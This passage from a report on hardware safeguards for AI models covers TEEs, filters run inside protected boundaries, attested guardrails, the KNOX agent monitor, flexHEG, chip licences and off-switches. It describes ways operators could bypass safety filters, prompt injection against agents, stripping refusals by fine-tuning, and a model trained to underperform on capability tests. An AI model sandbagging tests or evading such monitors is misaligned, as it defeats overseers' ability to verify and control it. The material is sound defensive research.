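Support on Blackwell changed recently, which may explain some of the confusion. NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 series of drivers list protection for the B200 only in single-GPU form. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the links between eight protected GPUs didn't work, and NVIDIA replied that a later release would support them. The user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for protected containers now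 includes the B200 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU form. It also requires all the GPUs in a server to belong to one protected virtual machine, so the bank couldn't use four for the licensed model and four for something else.

Rubin is the NVIDIA hardware generation after Blackwell. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would begin selling it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA describes the Rubin NVL72 rack as a single protected area that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. If the customer buys this newest hardware, a developer no longer has to leave part of a model with several trillion weights unprotected.

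### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured the losses of 1% to 7.5% on Blackwell, a chip it sells. *OpenPcc* provides an outside measurement on an older H100 with an Intel CPU, using a much smaller model of 8 billion weights. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, users waited a median of 6.73% longer for the first word fragment of an answer. The rest of the answer arrived 3.78% more slowly.

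The percentage varies with the size of the job because protection adds a small, roughly constant amount of work, which is a smaller share of a larger job. The initial wait grew by 28.9% for a single very short prompt, but by less than 1% for 64 long prompts at once. A full attestation took about two seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. With key release, the machine does this once, when it loads the model.

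Costs this low matter for safety because they leave an operator with little reason to switch the protection off.

### Closed models on customers' premises

Companies use the same hardware to protect two different parties' secrets, and product announcements don't always make clear whose. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses it to protect the customer. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that in September the company added TEEs to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer dedicated machines. Cohere promises in its *Security Model* that neither it nor the cloud company can read a customer's prompts or the answers. The customer's software encrypts each prompt with a key generated inside the TEE.

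This is key release in reverse, because the secret is the prompt and the customer withholds it until the attestation check passes. It does not guarantee that the weights stay hidden from a customer who owns the server. It also prevents Cohere's staff from reading prompts to look for misuse, so any filter that needs the readable text has to run inside the TEE or on the customer's side. Cohere lists remaining risks that include leaks through timing and similar signals, and attacks by people with deep physical access to the hardware. Some firmware from the hardware vendors and cloud companies is closed, so outsiders can confirm its version but not inspect it.

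There is now also a product for protecting weights from the owner of the building. NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to 新浪网's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) run them on dedicated servers that belong to cloud companies or other businesses, without another company's virtualisation software underneath. Cohere plans to add it to Model Vault. NVIDIA says that the AI developer operates and verifies the machines itself, and that the owner of the infrastructure stays outside the protected boundary. With this product, the bank would host servers that its own administrators do not run.

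NVIDIA also lists customers that already protect weights on business premises. Deepgram, which makes speech models, does so with the security company Fortanix for clients in regulated industries. The example closest to a closed frontier model comes from SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, which works with the computer maker Dell to protect "proprietary model weights" on Blackwell GPUs in Dell's systems for businesses. NVIDIA's one-sentence summary of this work does not name the model or the customers, and it does not mention any attempt to extract the weights by someone with access to the servers.

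## Running the safeguards inside the protected boundary

Suppose the bank's server passes every check, receives the key and loads the licensed model inside a TEE, but the filter runs outside the TEE as an ordinary program. An administrator can then send prompts straight to the model. The weights stay secret and the attestation report stays valid, but the model answers requests that the filter would have blocked.

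To prevent this, the developer has to put the filter inside the protected boundary and close every other way of reaching the model. Services that promise privacy have another reason to put the filter there, because it needs readable text and the provider has promised not to see any. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that such a provider can still screen for abuse if the classifiers run inside the TEE.

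### Making the filter the only way in

WhatsApp already runs a filter this way. Its users can ask for an AI summary of unread messages, and its owner, Meta, promises that it cannot read the messages. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group, explains that a program called the Orchestrator receives the messages inside a TEE and passes them to a model that writes the summary. A second model, the Output Guard, checks whether the summary meets Meta's standards. Each model has its own TEE and its own GPU, and the programs check one another's attestation before they connect. Meta's technical guide, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), adds that Meta can specify which TEEs may connect to which. For example, if only the Orchestrator may connect to the summarising model, an administrator's laptop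 can't reach it.

The reviewers spent 115 person-days on the system and reported 21 findings, two of which show how a filter could be bypassed. In one, the software that manages the virtual machines could have attached extra network connections to a TEE. The reviewers worried about private messages leaking out, but a prompt could also come in through such a connection. In the other, nobody checked how old an approved software image was, so an attacker could have kept using one with known flaws indefinitely. An old image with a weaker filter would also have passed. Meta fixed both problems by removing the virtual machines' ordinary network interfaces and making approval of their base image expire after a period of weeks.

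An attacker could also use debugging tools, which can pause a running program and change what it does next. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled debugging among the basic properties of a TEE for this kind of work.

An operator may be able to make a filter ineffective without changing its code. Many filters give each text a score and block any text that scores above a threshold. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the program is unchanged but blocks almost nothing. Gloria Z reports that auditors from Trail of Bits found WhatsApp's design especially vulnerable to incomplete measurement, and argues that the measurement must include feature flags, environment variables and start-up options. Meta records the hashes of its integrity-check thresholds in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, so a change to them leaves a record.

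The filter can also stop running. If it has its own machine, an operator can unplug that machine and leave the model running. The program that connects them therefore has to withhold the model's answer whenever it gets no verdict from the filter.

### Tying the filter to the weights

None of this prevents an operator from starting a second virtual machine with the model but no filter. Gloria Z notes that neither machine can inspect the other, so the first would keep producing clean reports.

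If the key broker releases the key to a model's weights only to software that includes the filter, a second machine without the filter can't decrypt them. This is the main way to bind a safeguard to a model. It doesn't work for an open-weight model, which can still run on the second machine because the weights are public and the broker has nothing to withhold.

Binding the filter and the weights through one measurement means that every improvement to the filter needs a new approval. Anthropic has suggested a looser arrangement in which the small trusted loader that holds the weights would run the model only after receiving a signature from a safety classifier. Engineers could then change the serving software around the loader as often as they liked, because that software could not produce the signature. Anthropic mentions the idea in only half a sentence, as something it may find necessary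 for more capable models.

The signature would have to cover the exact prompt and the conversation before it, or someone could have a harmless prompt signed and submit a different one. It would not cover the model's answer, so a filter on answers would have to run separately, between the model and the exit from protected memory. Naskar's design for small devices ties the filter to the model more weakly, because it checks only the app's publisher, and a version released before the filter existed would still unlock the weights.

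### Proof-of-Guardrail

All these arrangements protect the developer against whoever runs the machine. Someone who chats with an AI agent online has a different problem, because the agent's developer may advertise a filter and never switch it on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets the user check whether the filter is running. They use "guardrail" to mean a safeguard that inspects or restricts what an agent does.

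The developer wants to keep the agent private, including its instructions, while the user needs to know what ran. Jin and colleagues split the software into a public wrapper program and the developer's private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper at start-up. The wrapper loads the agent only after this measurement, which does not cover the agent.

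When a user sends a prompt, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains an answer. It then computes

d = H(prompt, answer)

and asks the TEE for an attestation document, which the hardware signs. The document contains d and the wrapper's measurement. The user, who needs no connection to the developer for this, makes three checks:

1. The signature leads back to the TEE's maker.
2. The measurement equals the one the user computes from the wrapper's published source code.
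3. The hash of the prompt and answer on the user's screen equals d.

The first two checks establish that this exact wrapper ran. Its code, which anyone can read, produces d only for answers that have gone through the guardrail, so the third check shows that a particular answer went through it. Unlike key release, the scheme gives each answer its own proof.

Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to messages by itself, which they deployed as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE whose measurements and signatures depend on Amazon. That suits a developer who rents a server from Amazon, but it would not help if a bank ran the model in its own building.

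The Telegram version also has a gap because it leaves the prompt out of the hash. The proof shows that an answer went through the guardrail but not which question it answered, so a dishonest developer could take a screened "Yes, that is safe" and attach it to another question.

The team simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The user's check caught every change. A working hash and signature should do this, so the results show that the team implemented the scheme correctly. None of the trials involved a developer who leaves the guardrail intact and looks for answers it will miss.

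**Cost.** Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, because of encryption and the extra steps that network traffic takes:

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's answer, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact-checker | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's answer, fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

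Producing the proof took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five thousandths of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, because the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory. The more expensive server still costs only about $140 a month, and neither price includes running an AI model.

### The filter model was somewhere else

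Every model call went to an outside service, so neither machine ran a model. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The safety filter was Llama Guard 3, a model with 8 billion weights that labels text as safe or unsafe. The wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to hosted models.

So the hardware measured the code that requested a verdict, but the verdict came from a computer that nobody had attested. The proofs would still have been valid if that computer had run a different model or returned "safe" every time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this. The wrapper's public code shows which services it calls, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

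This is a weakness of the experiment more than of the idea. A model with 8 billion weights fits easily on one protected GPU, and WhatsApp's Output Guard already runs on one. A developer who ran the filter this way could include its weights in the measurement, but would pay much more than $0.192 an hour.

### How much a valid proof is worth

Even a genuine Llama Guard misses a lot. Jin and colleagues tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that it caught 54% of the unsafe content (a recall of 0.54). At that rate, about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe answers like those in the test would reach users, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

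The filter also blocked 11% of the safe content. Suppose 1% of 100,000 messages are unsafe and the filter performs as it did in the test. It would block 540 of the 1,000 unsafe messages and about 10,900 of the 99,000 safe ones, or about 20 safe messages for every unsafe one. An operator who received that many complaints would have a strong reason to loosen the threshold, which would let more unsafe messages through.

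Stronger filters exist, and improving them was not the paper's goal, but the hardware does nothing to improve these numbers. Jin and colleagues write that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", and they worry that users will read it that way. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent has found a way to get false advice past the guardrail, and the agent can still present a valid proof with every misleading answer.

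### A filter that anyone can study

The user's second check works only if the wrapper's source code is public. Attackers can then download the filter and test it in private as often as they like, without the operator seeing their failed attempts or closing their accounts. If the filter were hidden, they would have to practise on the live service, where the operator might notice. Updates are also slow, because each new version of the filter has a new measurement that users must accept. Until they do, they will go on trusting the old version, including any weakness that attackers have already found.

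Jin and colleagues' first reply is that users should insist on guardrails that a wider community has vetted through research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks, since few users can judge a filter from its code. This should raise the quality of the filters in use, but it doesn't stop attackers from practising on a filter in private, and they have more to gain from practising on one that everybody uses.

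Their other reply concerns the private agent. The TEE never measured this agent, so if the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might disable or bypass the guardrail. They suggest that the wrapper accept only text from the developer, such as instructions to the model, and refuse anything executable. This is a good rule and fairly easy to apply, but a developer whose agent depends on its own private code could not follow it, and it would not fix any flaw in the wrapper itself.

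Meta, by contrast, keeps its models and their instructions private and publishes only their hashes in Cloudflare's log, though it promises to let eligible researchers inspect its programs. An attacker therefore can't get a copy of the Output Guard to test attacks on. Outsiders also can't measure its recall unless Meta agrees to something like an attested safety test. They can establish from the log that Meta has registered a particular model. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the parts that are not open source.

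Meta's privacy promise also removes the usual advantage of a hidden filter, because Meta designed the system so that its own staff cannot infer a classifier's verdict, even from the amount of traffic between the programs. If someone set off the Output Guard a thousand times, Meta would see none of the verdicts. OpenAI has described a compromise for its planned private service, in which automated systems could pass the most serious cases to a small team of human reviewers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* expresses doubt that this can work, because a provider that can see messages meeting some criteria can later widen the criteria.

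### Checking what an agent does

Text filters are poorly suited to agents that send emails, open files and run programs. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system for such agents, meant for regulators who want to watch an AI product in a controlled setting before it goes on sale. The system runs on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100, both in protected mode.

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect product reviews from a website and email a summary to a colleague. Before the agent reads anything from the web, a separate planning model turns the request into a policy. The policy lists the expected steps in order (fetch the reviews, then send an email to that address), the operating-system functions those steps need, any privacy law that applies, and the conditions for stopping. A monitor inside the TEE then compares the hash of each step the agent proposes with the hash of the next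 step on the list. If a review contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger and the agent tries to obey it, the hashes won't match and the monitor will block the step.

KNOX records every step and every verdict in a chain:

new value = H(old value ‖ step number ‖ hash of the record)

The hardware signs the final value, so a regulator who recomputes the chain can detect any record that someone has removed, altered or moved. The records also include hashes of the weights of the planning model, the agent's model and the model that judges legal questions. Nobody could therefore replace the judging model unnoticed, whereas an outside service could have replaced Llama Guard without anyone knowing.

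Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 simulated tasks with 40 kinds of tool, such as email and shopping, which returned placeholder results. When the rule was an exact comparison, the monitor made no mistakes in blocking or allowing. Its one gap was that it couldn't detect calls to the operating system made from inside a compromised tool's own code. The team ran 100 tests of forbidden calls, some passing through the monitor and some made from inside a tool. The monitor alone stopped all of the first kind but only 48% of the second, or 74% overall. With limits in the operating system as well, KNOX stopped every call of both kinds.

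Privacy law does not reduce to an exact comparison. A hospital's agent may send a patient's results to an insurer for payment, while sending the same results to a marketing company may be illegal. KNOX gives these decisions to an AI judge, a model with 9 billion weights. Its results varied with the model that drove the agent:

| Agent's model | Violations blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
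| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores are based on few examples because the test set had only 75 violating cases and the team scored only those in which the agent actually sent the data.

KNOX added less than 1% to the running time of a system already inside a TEE. Duddu and colleagues didn't count the overhead of the TEE itself, which they put at under 7% based on earlier studies, so their result isn't comparable with the 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail.

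The perfect results also depend on an attacker who can only plant text for the agent to read. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks. They point out that the signed evidence shows which operating-system functions the policy allowed, but does not directly show that the machine installed the limits. They describe a fix but leave it for later work. The strict list also makes the agent less useful, because the monitor will block a harmless change of plan. Duddu and colleagues accept this for a regulator's test, where the share of blocked steps is itself informative, but it would probably irritate a bank's employees.

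For a rule such as "do not help anyone make a nerve agent", the bigger limitation is that KNOX checks an agent's actions against what the user asked for, so a user who asks for something dangerous gets a policy that permits the steps. KNOX's exact comparisons also can't check a chatbot's answer, because there is nothing to compare it with. For chatbots, Duddu and colleagues suggest replacing the policy with an AI judge that reads each prompt and answer, but that judge would also make mistakes, as Llama Guard does.

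## Rules built into the chip

The filters and monitors described so far are software, and an ordinary GPU will also run software that lacks them. If the bank's administrator switches off the GPU's protected mode, the licensed weights stay encrypted, but the chip still runs any model whose weights the administrator can read. Some researchers want to build the rules into the chip so that it can't do useful work without them. Their designs range from a firmware update for existing GPUs to a chip with one model's weights fixed in its wiring.

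### What a circuit can check

A chip can enforce only the rules that someone has turned into numbers:

| Rule | What the circuit compares |
|---|---|
| Run only this model | The hash of the loaded weights with an approved hash |
| Stop after a set amount of work | A counter with a limit |
| Run only with the regulator's permission | The signature on a licence with the regulator's public key |
| Send weights only to approved devices | The other device's certificate with a list |
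| Do not help anyone make a weapon | Nothing, because no number stands for "help" or "weapon" |

The first four rules concern identities, quantities and permissions, but the weapon rule concerns meaning. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question word for word, and their prompts will have the same hash. The poisoner can also keep rewording the question, and each version will have a different hash, so a list of forbidden hashes would never be complete. Judging the question requires a filter model such as Llama Guard, which makes errors.

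However, designers can replace the weapon rule with a rule about which software may run, such as "this model may run only with this filter". The hardware then enforces the pairing, and the filter determines what counts as help with a weapon.

### A second processor inside the seal

The most ambitious design, flexHEG, is meant to enforce pairings like this one and many other rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the report.

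A flexHEG device is a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip, all of the chip's memory and a guarantee processor. All data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world go through the guarantee processor. It can read this traffic and part of the AI chip's internal state, encrypt and sign outgoing data, and stop the AI chip.

If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the device's reports. The device can then no longer prove it is genuine. In a harsher version, the circuit also blows many microscopic fuses, which ruins the AI chip. The detection circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

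The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware, so they can change after the device is sold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the processor should accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised it. Those parties could be the chip's owner alone or a group of governments. An update could also change who has to approve the next one. To stop an owner from keeping old rules indefinitely, the device could require new firmware every three months and block the AI chip until it arrives.

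For the bank's licensed model, the pairing rule could work as follows:

1. The developer trains the model on flexHEG devices, which encrypt the weights before they leave.
2. The developer specifies which other devices may decrypt the weights, and the hash of the filter that must run with them.
3. The bank's device proves its identity and its current rules, and receives the key.
4. Its guarantee processor loads the model only with that filter, and releases only answers that have passed through it.

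Releasing a key to an ordinary TEE achieves something similar, but flexHEG would fix two of its weaknesses. If a model is trained on flexHEG devices, no unencrypted copy of the weights remains afterwards. The enclosure is also meant to withstand an owner with physical access, even a government, whereas TEE vendors don't claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

Petrie and colleagues' strongest argument for flexHEG devices concerns rival states. A government that suspects its rival of neglecting safety has a reason to neglect it too. Both might accept limits if each could check on the other, but a thorough inspection would reveal how the other's models work. A trusted third party could inspect in private and report only whether a state had complied, but there is no institution that all the major powers trust enough to do this. A flexHEG device could instead sign a statement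 that a model's training used less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the actual figure. The design would be open source, so each government could search it for hidden functions.

Proponents also argue that blocking a forbidden computation works where punishment does not, because terrorists may be indifferent to punishment and powerful states can resist it. Enforcement on the chip could also make it safer to share AI. A leading state could place its best model on devices in another country and guarantee that country permanent, private use of it, without letting it copy the model or remove its safeguards. Selling access over the internet doesn't offer that permanence, and handing over the weights gives up control.

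This argument is good for rules about quantities and pairings but weaker for rules about what a model can do. A device could test a model's abilities during training and stop if the score is too high, but a developer might train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They also expect flexHEG to govern only the frontier of AI, where training takes large numbers of specialised chips.

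They are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", although early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. Ansari rates the design as needing research and development, which in that survey means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Nobody has published how much an AI chip slows down when all its traffic goes through a second processor.

The hardware would also take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to their leading designs. New chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between about September 2030 and November 2034, but the design goals call for large-scale deployment by 2027.

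A retrofit could be quicker. Every AI server has network cards that carry data to and from its AI chips, and another company might be able to replace these with guarantee processors without much help from NVIDIA. But an owner could separate an added part from the AI chip more easily than one built into it.

### Licences that run out

A much simpler rule is that a chip works only while it has a valid licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a manufacturer could add to chips it has already sold. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip handles it in four steps:

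1. It checks the regulator's signature and its own identity number.
2. It checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used, and records the new number.
3. It adds the licence's cycles to its allowance and starts work.
4. It subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days. Engineers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. Its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

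The licence does not restrict what the chip computes. A smuggled chip would soon stop working, but a licensed one could run a model that never refuses a request. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because the aim was only to switch chips on and off.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, which more closely measures how much AI training a chip has done. A national regulator or treaty body would set each chip's budget and the chip would enforce it, so a large training run would need renewed approval. The authority could consider the developer's safety record before renewing, or halt large-scale AI development by refusing all renewals.

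RAND's version, which Ansari describes, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. Intel has sold a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay. At 1% speed, a training run planned for three months would take 25 years. The slowdown would do much less to prevent a single dangerous answer. If a chip normally writes 50 tokens a second and slows in proportion, a 300-token answer would take ten minutes instead of six seconds, and someone trying to make a nerve agent could wait that long.

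Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for firmware licensing would take three months of work, and a more robust version six. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, because the chips run only firmware that it has signed. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but they don't show how much protected memory is free for recording used licences. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per licence, licences for five years of use would have to last about 18 days each. With longer licences, chips would keep running for longer after regulators stopped issuing new ones, and owners could also save up unused licences. To discourage stockpiling, regulators could require proof that a chip had used its previous licences before they issued more.

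Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari still rated licensing enforced by hardware as needing research and development.

### Thousands of off-switches

A firmware licence relies on one mechanism, so one successful attack on it unlocks the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small "security blocks" in the chip. Each block performs a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

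A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

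The design turns a chip off when signed messages stop arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip in a shielded building. The blocks also store no secret that an attacker could extract, since a public key can only check signatures.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share of the chip is:

(40,000 × 10,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

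Petrie's design requires an attacker to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. This reverses the usual situation, in which a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one to work. If an attacker must disable all 10,000 blocks, and each attempt independently has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of unlocking the chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

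But identical blocks have the same flaws, and an attacker who steals the key that signs licences can forge valid licences for all of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs, including some that don't use public-key cryptography, and using different signing keys for different batches of chips.

These blocks enforce the same on-off rule as the firmware. Petrie suggests that later versions could accept licences for particular weights or approved computing jobs, so a chip could reject an unapproved fine-tuned model. Petrie leaves this for future work. It is a much harder problem, because a block that handles additions would need to determine which model the numbers belong to.

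The simpler version has unsolved engineering problems too. Leading chip designers would have to fit the blocks into their layouts, and a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence. The random numbers also have to be sent outside the data centre, which may worry operators whose data centres are deliberately cut off from outside networks. Petrie puts the data at about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would produce 160 kilobytes. Ansari gives this design the same rating as flexHEG.

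### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that would limit what anyone can do with the weights inside it, whereas licences control who can use a chip. People could use the weights to compute answers but could never read them out.

The module's memory would have two parts. The first would store the weights, and the developer could write to it only once. The second would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would let the processor use the weights in its calculations without copying them into the second part. The processor would have only the instructions needed to run a model, and none of the general-purpose commands that could copy data elsewhere. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. Users would reach the module through a narrow interface that accepts prompts and returns answers.

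A TEE depends on dozens of components, including an operating system and drivers, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would contain no operating system. Its simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

Unlike a licence, the module directly protects a model's trained refusals. Gekker and colleagues note that someone with the weights can remove refusals by fine-tuning on relatively few examples. An owner could not do this to the copy in the module, because the store can't be rewritten and the processor has no instructions for training. A user might still get a dangerous answer with a clever prompt, but this would not permanently remove the model's refusals. However, if "write-once" is meant literally, the developer can't repair a flawed model without replacing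 the hardware.

Several problems remain:

- **The processor.** Banks already use sealed modules to protect cryptographic keys, but these contain fairly simple circuits. A weight module needs the power of a full GPU, and the target is to lose less than 10% of normal performance.
- **The interface.** Every answer reveals something about the model, and a rival can train an imitation on enough of them. The module could return less detail, add noise or look for suspicious patterns of queries, but researchers don't yet know how to set a safe limit.
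- **The enclosure.** The existing US standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, was not written to stop highly resourced states. Leading firms estimate 18 months to four years of development for protection against them.
- **Updates.** New firmware changes the module's measurement, so engineers need a way to fix bugs without breaking attestation or leaving the device briefly exposed.

Gekker and colleagues say the complete module is probably several years from being ready for production.

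### Weights fixed in silicon

The Toronto startup Taalas has already put a model's weights permanently into a chip, for speed and cost rather than safety. Its HC1, introduced in early 2026, has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, wired into its circuits. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as fast as competing systems. Taalas offered it through a demonstration chatbot and a trial service that developers could apply to use in their own programs.

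According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the HC1 can't run any model other than the one built into it. This identity rule needs no licence or signature because the chip can't load different base weights. There is no key to steal, and a thief who took a thousand of these chips couldn't use them to train a new model.

But the chip's behaviour is not fixed. Bajic says that customers can change how much text the model considers at once, and can fine-tune it with adapters, the small files of corrections described earlier. *Taalas HC1*, an independent analysis, explains that the chip also has rewritable memory, which holds the fine-tuned weights. The model therefore computes with a sum:

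weights in use = weights in the wiring + corrections in memory

Someone who can write to the adapter memory can change the sum without changing the wiring. An adapter trained to remove refusals would go in the same place as one trained to improve customer service. A designer could prevent this by leaving out the adapter memory, but customers would lose a feature they value.

Hard-wiring a model's weights into a chip also makes any mistakes in them permanent. *AI baked into silicon* compares such a chip to an open-weight model because, in both cases, the maker can't see how people use it, revoke access or correct a dangerous flaw. Taalas says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months, but somebody would still have to replace the chips already in use.

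The wired model also differs slightly from the one Meta released. To save space, Taalas stores each weight in only three or six bits, which Bajic acknowledges reduces quality. Anyone relying on safety tests of the original would need to repeat them on the chip. The HC1 also places no limit on other copies of the model, since the original is public. heise online points out that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer.

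Hard-wired weights are the closest of these designs to ordinary commercial use. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its second generation of chips by winter. In August 2026 AMD announced that it was buying the company, subject to regulatory approval. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*, reports that AMD will keep its general-purpose GPUs, which can run any model, alongside the new chips.

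### The dispute over off-switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the alleged backdoor could work as a remote off-switch. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the backdoor existed.

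NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber's reply, says that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that such controls create a single point of failure, which hackers could use to disable equipment on a large scale. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. The statement's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. NVIDIA also compares an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

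Part of this argument applies only to secret controls. Petrie's licences would be public, and the flexHEG design would be open to inspection. NVIDIA also has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, although Petrie points out that licensing might let chip makers sell to countries where export controls now block sales.

The concern about a single point of failure also applies to open schemes. Petrie acknowledges that someone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Losing the connection to the issuer could also stop the chips. Petrie proposes backup keys in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery of licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. These would make an accidental shutdown less likely, but they don't address deliberate abuse by the issuer.

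A government could refuse licences to a political opponent or a trade rival, and the chip would stop as it would for a safety violation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that governments could also use carelessly designed mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept another country having the power to turn off their chips.

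NVIDIA already has some power over the chips it has sold because it signs their firmware. But an owner who distrusts a new version can usually decline it and keep using the chip. Expiring licences or flexHEG's compulsory updates would take that choice away.

### Shared approval

Supporters of off-switches reply that no single party needs to hold the keys. Petrie suggests that a licence could require signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group. Petrie and colleagues extend the idea to governments, which could jointly approve new rules or large training runs.

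The number of signatures required makes a big difference. Suppose that each key holder has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and a 5% chance of failing to sign a legitimate licence when asked. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the holders as independent:

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can forge licences | Chance that a legitimate licence is blocked |
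|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring signatures from two of three key holders reduces the risk that someone forges a licence and the risk that one holder blocks it. Requiring all three makes forgery extremely unlikely but lets any one holder stop a chip that needs fresh licences by refusing to sign. A treaty that required unanimous approval to keep chips running would let any member turn off everyone's chips.

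Governments can coordinate, although the table treats them as independent. If two of the three are allies, they can shut down the third's chips together. The choice of key holders therefore matters at least as much as the cryptography. Ansari lists that choice among the unanswered questions, along with how to manage the keys and what to do when a holder doesn't respond. Nobody has built a prototype of shared approval for training runs, and Ansari rates it as speculative, the lowest of the survey's four levels of readiness.

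Petrie and colleagues also propose permanently allowing some computing jobs, so that no later rule could block them. A hospital could then rely on its scanners whatever the key holders decided. But if researchers later found that one of these jobs was dangerous, the key holders could not block it.

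## Copied models and hardware outside the scheme

A licence can stop one GPU, and a guarantee processor can block a model from loading without its filter. Neither affects a copy of the model running on somebody else's computer. The constraints that still apply there depend on what the copier took and which computers will run it.

### Four kinds of copy

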